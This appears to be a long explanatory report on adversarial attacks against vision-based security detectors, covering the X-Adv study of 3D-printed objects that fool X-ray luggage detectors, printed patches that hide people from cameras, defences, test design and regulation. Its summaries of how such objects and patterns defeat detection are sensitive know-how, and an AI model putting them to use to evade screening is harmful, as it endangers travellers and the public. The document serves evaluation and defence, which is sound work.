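When an X-ray beam crosses several objects, the fractions of the beam they let through multiply. Two objects that let through 50% and 40% on their own let through 20% together. The image records only this product for each line through the bag, so a stacked book, charger and knife merge into a single shadow.

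The same formula explains why printed colour has no effect. A layer of ink a hundredth of a millimetre thick, with a *μ* of 1 per centimetre, would let through 99.9% of the beam whether the ink was red or black. An object's thickness, density and outline do change the image.

Many scanners calculate the colours on a screener's monitor by measuring the beam at two energies, because a single measurement can't distinguish a thin, dense object from a thick, light one. An object with a *μ* of 2 and a thickness of 0.5 cm lets through 37% of the beam, as does one with a *μ* of 0.5 and a thickness of 2 cm. If the two coefficients fall to 1 and 0.4 at the higher energy, the objects let through 61% and 45%, so the scanner can tell them apart. It then typically shows organic material in orange, metal in blue and mixtures in green.

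### What X-Adv measured

To compute a shape, an attacker needs to know how each small change to an object would alter the detector's score. Liu and colleagues scanned samples of known thickness and fitted a formula that predicts how an object will look in the X-ray image. Their program could then work backwards from the score to the shape, much as earlier programs did with the pixels of a printed pattern. Shielding an item behind dense material is a different method, which they say is easy to notice in practice.

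The attacks targeted two general detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and two designed for luggage, DOAM and LIM. The attacker had full access to each detector. The digital tests used OPIXray, which has 8,885 synthesised images of five kinds of cutting tool, and HiXray, which has 45,364 images from airport scanners and includes batteries, liquids and lighters. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over all classes.

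| Detector | OPIXray, no attack | OPIXray, unoptimised objects | OPIXray, computed objects | HiXray, no attack | HiXray, computed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72% | 61% | 19% | 63% | 33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65% | 53% | 23% | 67% | 39% |
| DOAM | 74% | 68% | 23% | 63% | 39% |
| LIM | 73% | 66% | 22% | 65% | 33% |

The unoptimised objects, which served as the control, lowered detector performance by 6 to 12 percentage points on OPIXray, so extra clutter explains only a small part of the drop. The attack barely affected laptops, whose AP on DOAM fell from 97% to 95%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop fills so much of the image that plenty of evidence remains for the detector to use.

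Objects computed to fool one detector also worked against the others, leaving their mean average precision (mAP) between 27% and 55% on the OPIXray dataset. But all four detectors use the same feature-extracting network, VGG-16, which probably helped the attack transfer between them.

For the physical test, the team computed the objects on DOAM and had them 3D-printed in metal. They put the objects in boxes with everyday belongings and ran them through a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports, which produced 80 images. They tested the objects on three detectors.

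| Detector | No attack | Objects where the program put them | Slightly shifted or turned | Placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91% | 33% | 51% | 76% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| LIM | 96% | 29% | 51% | 77% |

The attack was much weaker when the objects moved, as the contents of real luggage do. This suggests turning a suspicious bag and scanning it again could help, though Liu and colleagues didn't test that. The physical tests had no control with ordinary metal objects, so clutter may account for some of the drop in the last column.

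Liu and colleagues scanned their printed objects with a commercial machine but ran the images through detectors they had trained themselves, because the manufacturer's detection software is a trade secret. They write that they attacked a commercial inspection system, but the experiment shows only that the objects keep their effect when a real machine scans them, not how any product on sale would respond.

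The fall in mAP is also a weaker guide to missed weapons than it seems. The main version of the attack was designed to make the detector give a wrong label. If the detector labels a folding knife as a utility knife, its mAP falls, but the screener still gets an alarm. This version also produced many confident boxes around things that weren't prohibited, which lowers mAP but would draw attention to the bag. A second version was designed to make the detector treat prohibited items as background. On OPIXray, it reduced DOAM's mAP to 39%, compared with 23% for the main version, but it caused more misses (1,632 compared with 1,274, at a strict threshold of 0.8). A buyer comparing detectors should therefore ask for the number of bags that raised no alarm, as well as mAP.

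### Three countermeasures

Liu and colleagues tried three defences. In the simplest, they pasted one to four random patches, coloured like common materials, into training images and trained the detector on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. DOAM's mAP under attack on OPIXray rose from 23% to 47%, and its mAP on clean images stayed at 74%. In the physical test, mAP under attack rose from 33% to 51%, while mAP on clean images fell by less than one point. This defence takes little compute because the patches are made without computing an attack.

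The strongest defence was adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images. An SSD trained on X-Adv objects different from those in the test had an mAP of 53% under attack and 73% on clean images, while the ordinary SSD had 19% under attack. In the physical test, a detector trained this way scored 59% under attack and 91% without one. Training on a more common attack, which makes tiny changes across the whole image, gave little protection. A detector therefore seems to need training on attacks similar to the one it will face.

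The third defence was a separate classifier meant to recognise images containing adversarial objects. Liu and colleagues trained it on objects made by an older method and tested it on objects made by their own. It classified only 57% to 63% of OPIXray images and 75% to 77% of HiXray images correctly, and they concluded that it failed to generalise.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. They also report an area under the curve (AUC) of 97% to 99%, which is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The classifier therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, and its low accuracy probably came from a badly placed threshold. If clean images scored 0.1 to 0.3 and attacked ones 0.35 to 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 would miss every attack, while 0.33 would catch them all without a false alarm. The defender would need some examples of the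 new attack to find the right threshold, and even a small false-alarm rate would produce many needless searches.

None of the defences restored the detectors to their normal performance. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed their objects against the hardened detectors, as an adaptive attacker would. If they didn't, the results may overstate the protection. They suggest combining the classifier with adversarial training but don't report testing the two together.

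The researchers disclosed their results and countermeasures to two providers of X-ray inspection services and to a user at an airport checkpoint. They advised the providers to retrain their detectors on adversarial examples and to look for weaknesses by attacking their own models, to which they have full access. The paper doesn't report what the companies did.

### A public dataset, but no replication

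The team also released XAD, a dataset of 5,587 X-ray images that defenders can use without printing any adversarial objects themselves. The training set has 4,537 ordinary images, and the test set has 1,050. For the test set, the researchers packed boxes in 210 ways and scanned each arrangement five times, once without adversarial objects and then at four rising levels of attack. DOAM's mAP fell from 92% on the clean images to 73%, 50%, 31% and 28% at the four attack levels.

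Scanning the same arrangement at every level is a good design, because differences between bags can't explain the drop. The dataset's main limit is that all the prohibited items are cutting tools and all the images come from one model of scanner, so a good score is little evidence that a detector would find guns or explosives.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of X-Adv, or a stronger defence against this kind of object. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) cite X-Adv in *CRaFT-XDet* as evidence that luggage detectors are vulnerable. They trained their own detector on blurred, noisy and partly masked images to make it more robust, but report no test with adversarial objects. The figures for this attack therefore still come from one team's tests on detectors that are now several years old.

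### Scanners with several views

X-Adv attacked single images, but many newer scanners take two or more views from different angles. Objects that appear side by side from above may overlap from the side, and their outlines change too, so a shape computed for one view might not work in another. An attacker could average over both views when computing the shape, as with printed patterns, but the same solid object would then have to mislead the detector from both angles.

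How much a second view helps also depends on the software. According to *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025), existing dual-view detectors mostly merge the features of the two images without explicitly modelling whether the views fit together geometrically. They have more evidence than they would from one view, but they don't check whether an object in one view has a plausible counterpart in the other.

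Computed tomography (CT) scanners measure the bag from many angles and calculate the attenuation of each small cube inside it, which largely separates objects that overlap in a flat image. Wyssenbach, Kaufmann and Schwaninger (2025) write in *3D object training beyond the 2D screen* that airports are replacing 2D cabin-baggage scanners with CT. CT should make attacks based on shadows harder, but a neural network that analyses CT data still draws on the surroundings of each object, so objects with shapes computed to fool it might still succeed. No one seems to have published a test of such objects on a multi-view or CT system.

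The recent evidence on CT comes from a study of human screeners, *Detecting bombs in hold baggage* (Latscha, Merks and colleagues, 2025), which compared 3D images with pairs of 2D views. The details here are from a summary in the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss organisation that sells the training software used in the study (*Science & Security Issue 35*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 51 professional screeners to one type of image and showed them 256 bags, half of which contained a bomb. Image quality was the same for both groups. Screeners who could rotate and slice the image found more bombs, with no significant difference in false alarms, even though they had no working experience of 3D hold-baggage screening. The gain was especially valuable in cluttered bags. None of the bags contained an object designed to fool software, so the study shows only that CT can strengthen the human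 check behind a detector.

### The screener behind the detector

Liu and colleagues stress that an attacker would still find it hard to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors also check luggage. They advised the airport checkpoint to take care to employ such inspectors. Human inspection is a strong safeguard where a screener looks at every image. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how screeners at cabin-baggage checkpoints decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless. Suspicious bags go to a secondary search, typically by hand and with an explosives trace test.

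In hold-baggage screening, by contrast, software flags suspicious areas and screeners inspect only the flagged bags, according to CASRA. A successful hiding attack there would also bypass the screener. X-Adv didn't test the explosives detectors used in those systems, so its results don't show whether those detectors share the weakness.

The software may influence even a screener who sees every bag. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) cites several studies in which people followed automated alarms more readily when a larger share of them were correct. A hiding attack aims to prevent an alarm, so the question there is whether a screener searches less carefully when a usually reliable detector raises none.

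### What threat image projection can measure

Airports already measure screeners' alertness with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The insertion can be made realistic because, under the attenuation law, the fractions of the beam that the bag and the threat let through multiply. Where the bag lets through 40% and the threat 30%, the combined image should show 12%.

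In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that screeners become more likely to miss real threats because they are so rare. Threat image projection (TIP) shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

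At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the inserted threats. That figure probably overstates the share of real threats they would find. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, for example because a threat seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays to be unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP) Within 3D X-ray* (2020) describes a method for CT scans that could avoid some of these mistakes by finding the empty spaces in a bag before inserting the threat.

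TIP doesn't measure a detector's resistance to spoofing. Its hit rate measures the screener's performance, and if the system inserts the threat after the detector has run, the detector never processes it. Inserting it earlier would let a team record the detector's misses too, but only of ordinary threats. A detector that finds nearly all ordinary threats could still fail on a bag containing an object whose shape was computed to fool it.

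TIP could, however, show how well screeners perform when the software misses something. Suppose they find 90% of the threats that the detector marks and 60% of those it doesn't. If the detector marks 95% of inserted threats, the overall hit rate is 88.5%. In a successful hiding attack, the relevant rate is 60%, because the detector has missed the threat. An airport can calculate that rate if it records the detector's output for each inserted threat alongside the screener's answer.

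To test spoofing itself, a team would have to insert threats together with adversarial objects before the detector runs. XAD could supply images for this, but pasted images can introduce errors. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) warns that an inserted threat looks unrealistic unless its noise and artefacts match the rest of the image, and that a mismatch can reveal the threat to the operator. A detector could also detect the mismatch and appear to resist the attack when it had only found the edge of the pasted image.

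## How resistance to spoofing is tested

Pasting a threat into an X-ray image is quick and repeatable, but the pasting can affect the result. Tests of camera systems involve the same trade-off. The more closely a test resembles real use, the fewer trials a team can run and the harder they are to repeat exactly.

| Level of test | What is real | Repeatability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern pasted into photographs | The scene and the target | Exact | A program decides how the pattern looks in the picture |
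| Simulation | Only the detector | Exact, with full control of weather, distance and angle | Simulated people and light differ from real ones |
| Printed or displayed pattern before a real camera | Pattern, camera and light | Partial | Few trials, often in one room |
| Staged trial in the deployed system | Everything, including settings and staff | Poor | Slow, disruptive and potentially dangerous |

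### Patterns pasted into photographs

In the simplest test, a program pastes a pattern flat onto photographs and counts how often the detector fails. This allows thousands of trials, but the pasted pattern is often too bright and faces the camera too squarely.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, made such tests more realistic, using 14,651 road signs in street photographs. For each sign, their program works out the tilt from the outline and distorts the pattern to match. It then adjusts the lighting with a simple formula:

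new brightness = *a* × pattern brightness + *b*

The program calculates *a* and *b* from the brightness of the sign's pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For example, if a fifth of the pixels are darker than 0.2 and a fifth are brighter than 0.6, then *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, the difference between 0.6 and 0.2. The pattern's black becomes 0.2 and its white becomes 0.6, so it keeps 40% of its contrast. The team checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed pattern.

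The table gives the share of signs that three detectors missed. The attacker had full access to each detector and computed one pattern for each class of sign.

| Detector | No pattern | One 25 cm square | Two 25 × 50 cm rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 15% | 50% |
| YOLOF | 19% | 34% | 73% |
| DINO | 14% | 32% | 63% |

The small pattern raised the miss rate by only 11 to 18 percentage points. On a version of the benchmark with 11 broader classes, Hingun and colleagues compared these realistic pictures with the usual synthetic test, which pastes a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The small pattern succeeded on 57% to 89% of the synthetic signs but on only 28% to 39% of the real ones. The synthetic test also did not predict which classes of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting explained much of the gap, since leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack's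 success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

The researchers concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than previously believed. That is reasonable for small stickers on road signs, but less certain for clothing, which can carry a much larger pattern. Even in the case of road signs, the largest pattern made two of the three detectors miss well over half the signs.

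### Simulated streets and reconstructed rooms

A simulator lets a team repeat the same scene with and without a pattern, down to the position of the sun. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to compare 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. For each attack in the main comparison, they generated 7,200 pictures covering ten kinds of weather, eight directions around the target, five distances and several other conditions.

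Attacks on vehicles reduced the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, but attacks on people reduced it by less than 20%. The patterns included the 2019 cardboard patch and T-shirt, and the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues, which was the most effective against person detectors. Lian and colleagues found that attacks performed worse than in the papers that introduced them, which they attribute to newer detectors and more demanding conditions.

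The test's design helps to explain the low figures. A pattern on the chest is invisible from behind, so one that worked perfectly from three of the eight directions and never from the other five would score 37.5%. *PADetBench* also uses patterns that other researchers had computed, mostly for other detectors, so it largely measures how well patterns transfer from one detector to another. This may be why its YOLO models seem robust, while Yan and colleagues, who computed new patterns for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, removed most of those detectors' average precision. The benchmark's results are therefore more informative about attackers who reuse old patterns than about those who can compute new ones.

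In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tried to combine the control of a simulator with a real location. They photographed a scene from many positions, rebuilt it with 3D Gaussian splatting and attached the pattern to an object inside the reconstruction. They then printed the same pattern, stuck it to the real object and photographed it from matching positions. The physical check covered seven scenes, with about 305 images each, and used an image classifier rather than a detector.

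Overall, the real pattern succeeded in 45.3% of photographs. The reconstruction predicted 46.0%, and a conventional pasted pattern predicted 51.7%. The conventional method's average was this close largely because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At less than a metre from the object and at least 45 degrees to the side, it predicted 60% success, while the real pattern succeeded in 0.2% of photographs.

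The reconstruction also overestimated the success rate for nearly straight-on views from more than three metres away, predicting 42% when the measured rate was 25%. Yuan and Zhang therefore drew their main conclusions only from shorter distances. This limitation matters for security because a camera on a station ceiling usually films people from farther away.

### Real patterns in front of real cameras

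*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is a public collection of 1,011 phone photographs of printed patterns, taken in public places by 20 volunteers. Its 60 patterns were designed to make detectors report objects that weren't there, including people, backpacks and suitcases, so it is one of the few physical datasets relevant to false-threat attacks. The table shows results for patterns tested on the same detector the attackers used to compute them.

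| Detector | Intended object reported: pasted / photographed | Any object reported: pasted / photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% / 17% | 89% / 43% |
| RetinaNet | 39% / 3% | 78% / 29% |
| SSD | 23% / 6% | 70% / 20% |

Part of the drop occurred because the printed patterns took up less of the picture, typically about 2%, compared with 5% to 25% for the pasted ones. Among Faster R-CNN patterns covering under 10% of the picture, the printed ones produced the intended object more often than the pasted ones (15% versus 7%), although they produced fewer false detections overall.

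The main test did not include photographs of plain discs and squares, which the figures for "any object" need as a control. Detectors often labelled round patterns as doughnuts and square ones as books or televisions, so a plain coloured disc might have caused some of the same errors. It is therefore unclear how much the computed pattern contributed. In *Segment and Complete* (2021), other researchers later marked the exact outline of each pattern to help test software that finds and removes such patterns.

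Volunteers with phones provide variety, but no two of their photographs are alike. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues developed a more repeatable procedure for *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025). They placed a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a room with controlled lighting. The screen showed one pattern after another while the camera, cut-out and lighting stayed the same. A blank screen and random noise served as controls. The team repeated this for six cut-outs, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees to the side and 20 degrees up or down. They then took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores.

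The method has limits as a physical test. It uses a screen, which emits light, so the results don't include losses from printing. The cut-out also doesn't reproduce walking or the creasing of clothes. But another laboratory could copy the set-up, which is hard to do with a video of one volunteer in a car park.

### What weakens a pattern outside the laboratory

Distance weakens a pattern because each camera pixel covers more of it. If a pattern alternates black and white squares and each pixel covers one of each, the camera records uniform grey. Shrinking the picture before it reaches the detector has the same effect.

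Bagley and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by grouping neighbouring pixels into clusters of a single colour. Earlier work had fixed the clusters before computing the pattern, but Bagley's program regroups the pixels at every step and calculates how changing each pixel would alter the clusters and, in turn, the detector's score. The resulting pattern has larger areas of solid colour, which survive shrinking better than fine detail does. In digital tests, their best pattern reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 16%, compared with 25% for Thys and colleagues' cardboard pattern and 92% for random noise.

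The new patterns also outperformed the older one at most distances in the screen test, though the effect of every computed pattern tended to fade as the camera moved away. Some results jumped unexpectedly, and the researchers suggest that ambient light and image processing may be responsible. The detector became less confident about cut-outs with no pattern as distance grew, so without controls, testers could mistake misses caused by distance alone for an effect of the pattern.

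*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) measured a similar loss of attack strength with distance, using a printed pattern and 540 phone images. The detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres.

Viewing angle matters too, because a tilted pattern looks narrower and its parts no longer line up as the attacker intended. Security cameras add a steep downward view, so *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on pedestrian detectors, placed its cameras three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors. A camera five metres up looks down at more than 20 degrees to see the chest of anyone within about ten metres. The screen test stopped at 20 degrees and nine metres, so it didn't cover an ordinary view from such a camera.

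Printing changes colours, and paper can cause glare. A camera's image processor then fills in missing colours, removes noise and sharpens edges before the detector receives the picture. To measure the processor's effect, *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) computed attacks meant to work with one processor and fail with others. The attacks succeeded more than 87% of the time on the intended processor, never on two simpler ones and less than 8% of the time on the remaining one. An ordinary pattern's success rate should fall less between processors because it isn't designed to fail on any of them, but these results show why testing with a single camera model isn't enough.

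Attackers can prepare for some of these losses. In the reconstructed scenes of *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang found that patterns computed without averaging over different views almost never worked away from the original position. Averaging over changes in position, size and tilt helped most, while penalties for unprintable colours made little difference. Hingun and colleagues found that lighting mattered more than geometry, but *AdvScene* did not vary the lighting, so the two results don't conflict.

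A spoofing pattern can lose the most effectiveness when the attacker doesn't know which detector it will face. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that early tests of person-hiding patterns mostly used YOLOv2 alone. When Bagley and colleagues digitally tested their YOLOv2 patterns on other models, average precision fell to between 27% and 44% on the two smallest versions of YOLOv5, but stayed near 78% on the largest and was about 70% on Faster R-CNN.

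The team also ran the physical test on unfamiliar detectors, but wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported". They would have been among the paper's most useful results for judging the risk to commercial products. If other teams also leave out their failures, published success rates will exaggerate how well patterns transfer to other detectors. The team deserves credit for mentioning the failure, and for publishing pictures of real people whom the pattern failed to hide in most of the positions tried.

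### How one test can produce several scores

Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 people in ordinary clothes and 60 of them when all 100 wear a pattern. Counting every miss gives the attack a 40% success rate. Yuan and Zhang subtract the misses that happen anyway, which gives an "attack gain" of 20 points. Lian and colleagues divide the detector's score under attack by its normal score and subtract the result from one, which gives 25%. Hingun and colleagues count only targets that the detector found without the pattern, which also gives 25% if the pattern doesn't reveal anyone the detector had missed. All these figures are correct, but readers can't compare them without knowing which formula each study used.

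A drop in average precision is harder to translate into missed alarms, because average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, not directly on the scores themselves. If a pattern lowers everybody's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and there are no false boxes, average precision remains 100%, but a system with a threshold of 0.7 would miss every person. Lian and colleagues prefer recall, the share of real targets found, because one minus recall is the miss rate. Recall is useful to a buyer only if it is measured at the threshold the site will use.

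What counts as one trial can matter more than the formula used to calculate the success rate. A per-frame rate is the share of frames in which the spoof causes the intended error. A track is the series of frames in which one camera follows one person, and a hiding attack succeeds on a track if it triggers no alarm. A visit lasts from the time a person enters the site until they leave, and a hiding attack succeeds only if no camera raises an alarm during that time.

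In a hypothetical test, ten people each walk past four cameras, which film each person for 250 frames. The system raises an alarm after five detections in a row. Pattern A hides the wearer completely from three cameras, but the fourth detects them in 100 consecutive frames. With pattern B, every camera repeatedly detects the wearer in four frames and misses them in the fifth.

| Measure | Pattern A | Pattern B |
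|---|---|---|
| Success per frame | 90% | 20% |
| Success per track | 75% | 100% |
| Success per visit | 0% | 100% |

Pattern A would have a high per-frame score but fail on every visit, whereas Pattern B has a low score even though nobody wearing it triggers an alarm. Real detections are less regular than this, but the example shows how a per-frame score can overstate or understate an attack's success. A false-threat attack succeeds on a visit if it triggers at least one alarm. Dela Cruz and colleagues also want surveillance tests to cover different cameras and distances.

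### How many trials are enough

A detector that withstands every attempt in a small trial may still be easy to fool. If a spoof works with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it never works in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

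| Independent trials with no failure | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

If a detector resists a spoof in all 20 trials, the supplier still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the spoof works one time in seven. If the detector fails once in *n* trials, the upper bound on the spoof's success rate is roughly 4.7/*n*, or about 8% for 60 trials.

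The same uncertainty applies to attackers' claims. Yan and colleagues report that their printed pattern worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, based on 20 trials per setting. If a pattern succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so small differences in success rate between distances may be due to chance. Hingun and colleagues argue more broadly that most physical experiments are too small to show more than that an attack is possible.

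Video makes samples look larger than they are. Ten visits with 250 frames each produce 2,500 frames, and if the detector never fails, the formula seems to give an upper bound of 0.12%. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture. If *k* frames from one visit have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent frames. With 250 frames and a correlation of 0.9, each visit is worth about 1.1 frames. The ten visits are then worth 11 independent trials, and the exact upper bound is about 24%. The simplest remedy is to count visits. Even visits aren't fully independent if the same tester wears the same coat past the same camera every time, so it is better to vary people, clothes and cameras than to repeat one walk 60 times.

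### A sound staged trial

Only a staged trial tests the whole chain, from the camera to the person who confirms or dismisses the alert. The French committee wanted operators to stage events, but few did. Airports can check their screeners every day by inserting threats into X-ray images, but a staged trial of a camera network requires someone to walk past the cameras.

Before the trial, the team should decide what counts as a miss, for example no alert within 30 seconds of a prop coming into view. It should also fix the number of visits and record the software version and threshold. Props should be harmless, such as clearly recorded training replicas and empty bags. The site's managers and the local police must know about every session, because a false gun alert can bring armed officers to a tester, just as it can to a pupil.

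Each spoofed visit needs matched controls. The same tester should take the same route in similar light without the spoof, and again with something that looks similar but shouldn't work. Wu and colleagues' upside-down poster was a good example of the second control. A test of a gun detector should also include a replica gun without the spoof, because the system might have missed the gun anyway. Mixing the order of these visits prevents a change in daylight from affecting only one condition.

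The trial should include the site's worst cameras as well as its best. If a detector finds the tester on 54 of 60 ordinary visits and on 51 of 60 spoofed ones, the difference could easily be chance. But if all the extra misses come from one camera, testers should run a second trial on that camera. When a vendor says a product has a defence, testers should also use an adaptive attack, meaning a spoof designed to defeat that defence, because a spoof designed for an unprotected detector may give false reassurance.

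Whether to warn staff depends on the purpose of the test. Warned staff can help check the software safely, but they will probably watch more closely than usual. To measure ordinary vigilance, the team should run a few sessions without telling reviewers and report those results separately. A supervisor should know about these sessions and be able to stop an alert before it reaches the police.

Testers need their own log of every attempt, since the alarm system doesn't record what it misses. A useful report gives the number of attempts, misses and false alarms for each camera and condition, and includes failures caused by a disconnected camera or a faulty processor. The supplier shouldn't train the software on the test recordings before the next trial, as happened with some of the staged events at Willesden Green.

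### What independent tests of gun detectors exist

No public, independent test of a commercial camera-based gun detector seems to report misses over a stated number of attempts, and none seems to cover deliberate spoofing. The trials at Cannes and Willesden Green come closest, but neither gives a usable detection rate for guns.

Many schools have bought these products without such figures. Omnilert told Undark that more than 600 schools use its software. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that researchers don't yet know how well they perform in the real world. A 2024 paper he co-wrote found little or no evidence that they had prevented shootings in places such as schools. Preventing shootings is a harder standard than detecting guns. Shootings are also too rare for one school's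 experience to show whether the software works, but staged trials could measure detection much sooner.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners rather than camera-based detectors, of deceptively advertising how reliably its scanners detect weapons. It cited a case in Utica, New York, where a student brought a knife through the scanners and later attacked a classmate. According to Undark, the settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. The settlement doesn't give a detection rate for Evolv's scanners or for any camera-based system.

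### Are computed patterns a realistic threat?

Researchers who design attacks often describe them as a practical danger. Thys and colleagues wrote in 2019 that intruders could "sneak around undetected" behind a small piece of cardboard. Yan and colleagues say their printed patches make people effectively invisible to detectors in real environments.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined attacks meant to hide objects. They found many of these attacks impractical because the attacker needs to know too much about the target system and has no good way to deliver the attack. Older methods of concealment can be cheaper and more effective. The researchers concluded that computed attacks pose less risk to the department's systems than the academic literature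 suggests.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a similar case across machine-learning security in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). They could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients for a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intruders. It argues that outsiders can't see such a system's internals or freely test inputs on it, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

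The comparison with networks only partly fits cameras. As with networks, an attacker in the street can't see the detector's scores. But the attacker can put any pattern in front of the lens, whereas network traffic must still work as traffic. The attacker also doesn't need to compute a pattern if someone else has published a suitable one. And where a product is built on a public model, the attacker has a closer stand-in for it than RAND's argument about military systems would suggest.

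The physical evidence supports the sceptics more than the attack papers' headlines suggest. Patterns work best at short range on a known detector, and Bagley and colleagues' failed transfer test is hard to reconcile with the idea of a shirt that defeats any camera. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that it is unclear how the standard academic model of an attacker applies to deployed vision systems. A thief can wear a hood or avoid the camera's view with far less effort.

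Nobody seems to have documented a malicious use of a computed pattern against a deployed security camera system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of such cases. It warns that academics carried out some of them without malice, even when the target was a real product. These demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not that criminals have a reason to use it.

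The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that the attacks don't happen. A successful hiding attack raises no alarm, so staff may never look at the recording. But they usually would check it after a theft or an assault, and a brightly patterned shirt would still be visible in the video. If the attacks were frequent, they would probably have been noticed by now. Staged items are still realistic, because an attacker needs no gradients to use them, and ordinary toys and bags already cause the same errors by accident.

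### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act addresses spoofing directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires those systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model make mistakes, which the Act calls adversarial examples. The article does not set a pass mark or require a particular test.

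Many of the detectors discussed here probably fall outside that category. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include remote biometric identification, certain police tools and safety components in road traffic and utilities. A camera system that only reports a gun, a bag or a person in a closed area doesn't clearly match any entry. It could match one if it also recognises individuals by their bodies or serves as a safety component at a site such as a power station. Airport screening equipment comes under separate aviation security law. Under the Act, the EU must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes the technical rules for AI in that equipment.

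The dates also changed under an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) in March 2025. This voluntary guide defines attacks, including those that use physical objects, and describes defences. It warns that many proposed defences failed against stronger attacks and recommends testing new ones against attackers who adapt to them. A supplier can't be certified as compliant with the guide, so a buyer can learn little from a claim to "follow NIST AI 100-2" without seeing the test results.

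EN 304 223, a December 2025 standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement. Developers must test a system's security before release, and the organisation that operates it must test it before deployment with the developer's support. The standard recommends that testers be independent and have relevant skills, and that developers share their findings with operators. It doesn't set how many people should walk past a camera in a test or what share of them the system may miss, so a buyer has to put those numbers in the contract.

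## Detectors trained or built to withstand printed patterns

A supplier whose detector fails a patch test can retrain it on attacked images, add a filter that removes suspicious patterns before the detector runs, or run the detector on many partly masked copies of each picture. All three methods have raised scores in published tests, most of which used patterns pasted digitally into pictures. How much they help depends heavily on whether the attacker planned for the defence.

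### Attacks designed around a defence

Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, which removes much of a computed pattern's effect. *Segment and Complete* tested this defence for Faster R-CNN on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. A 100-by-100-pixel pattern lowered the detector's mAP from 49% to 14%, and JPEG compression raised it to 37%.

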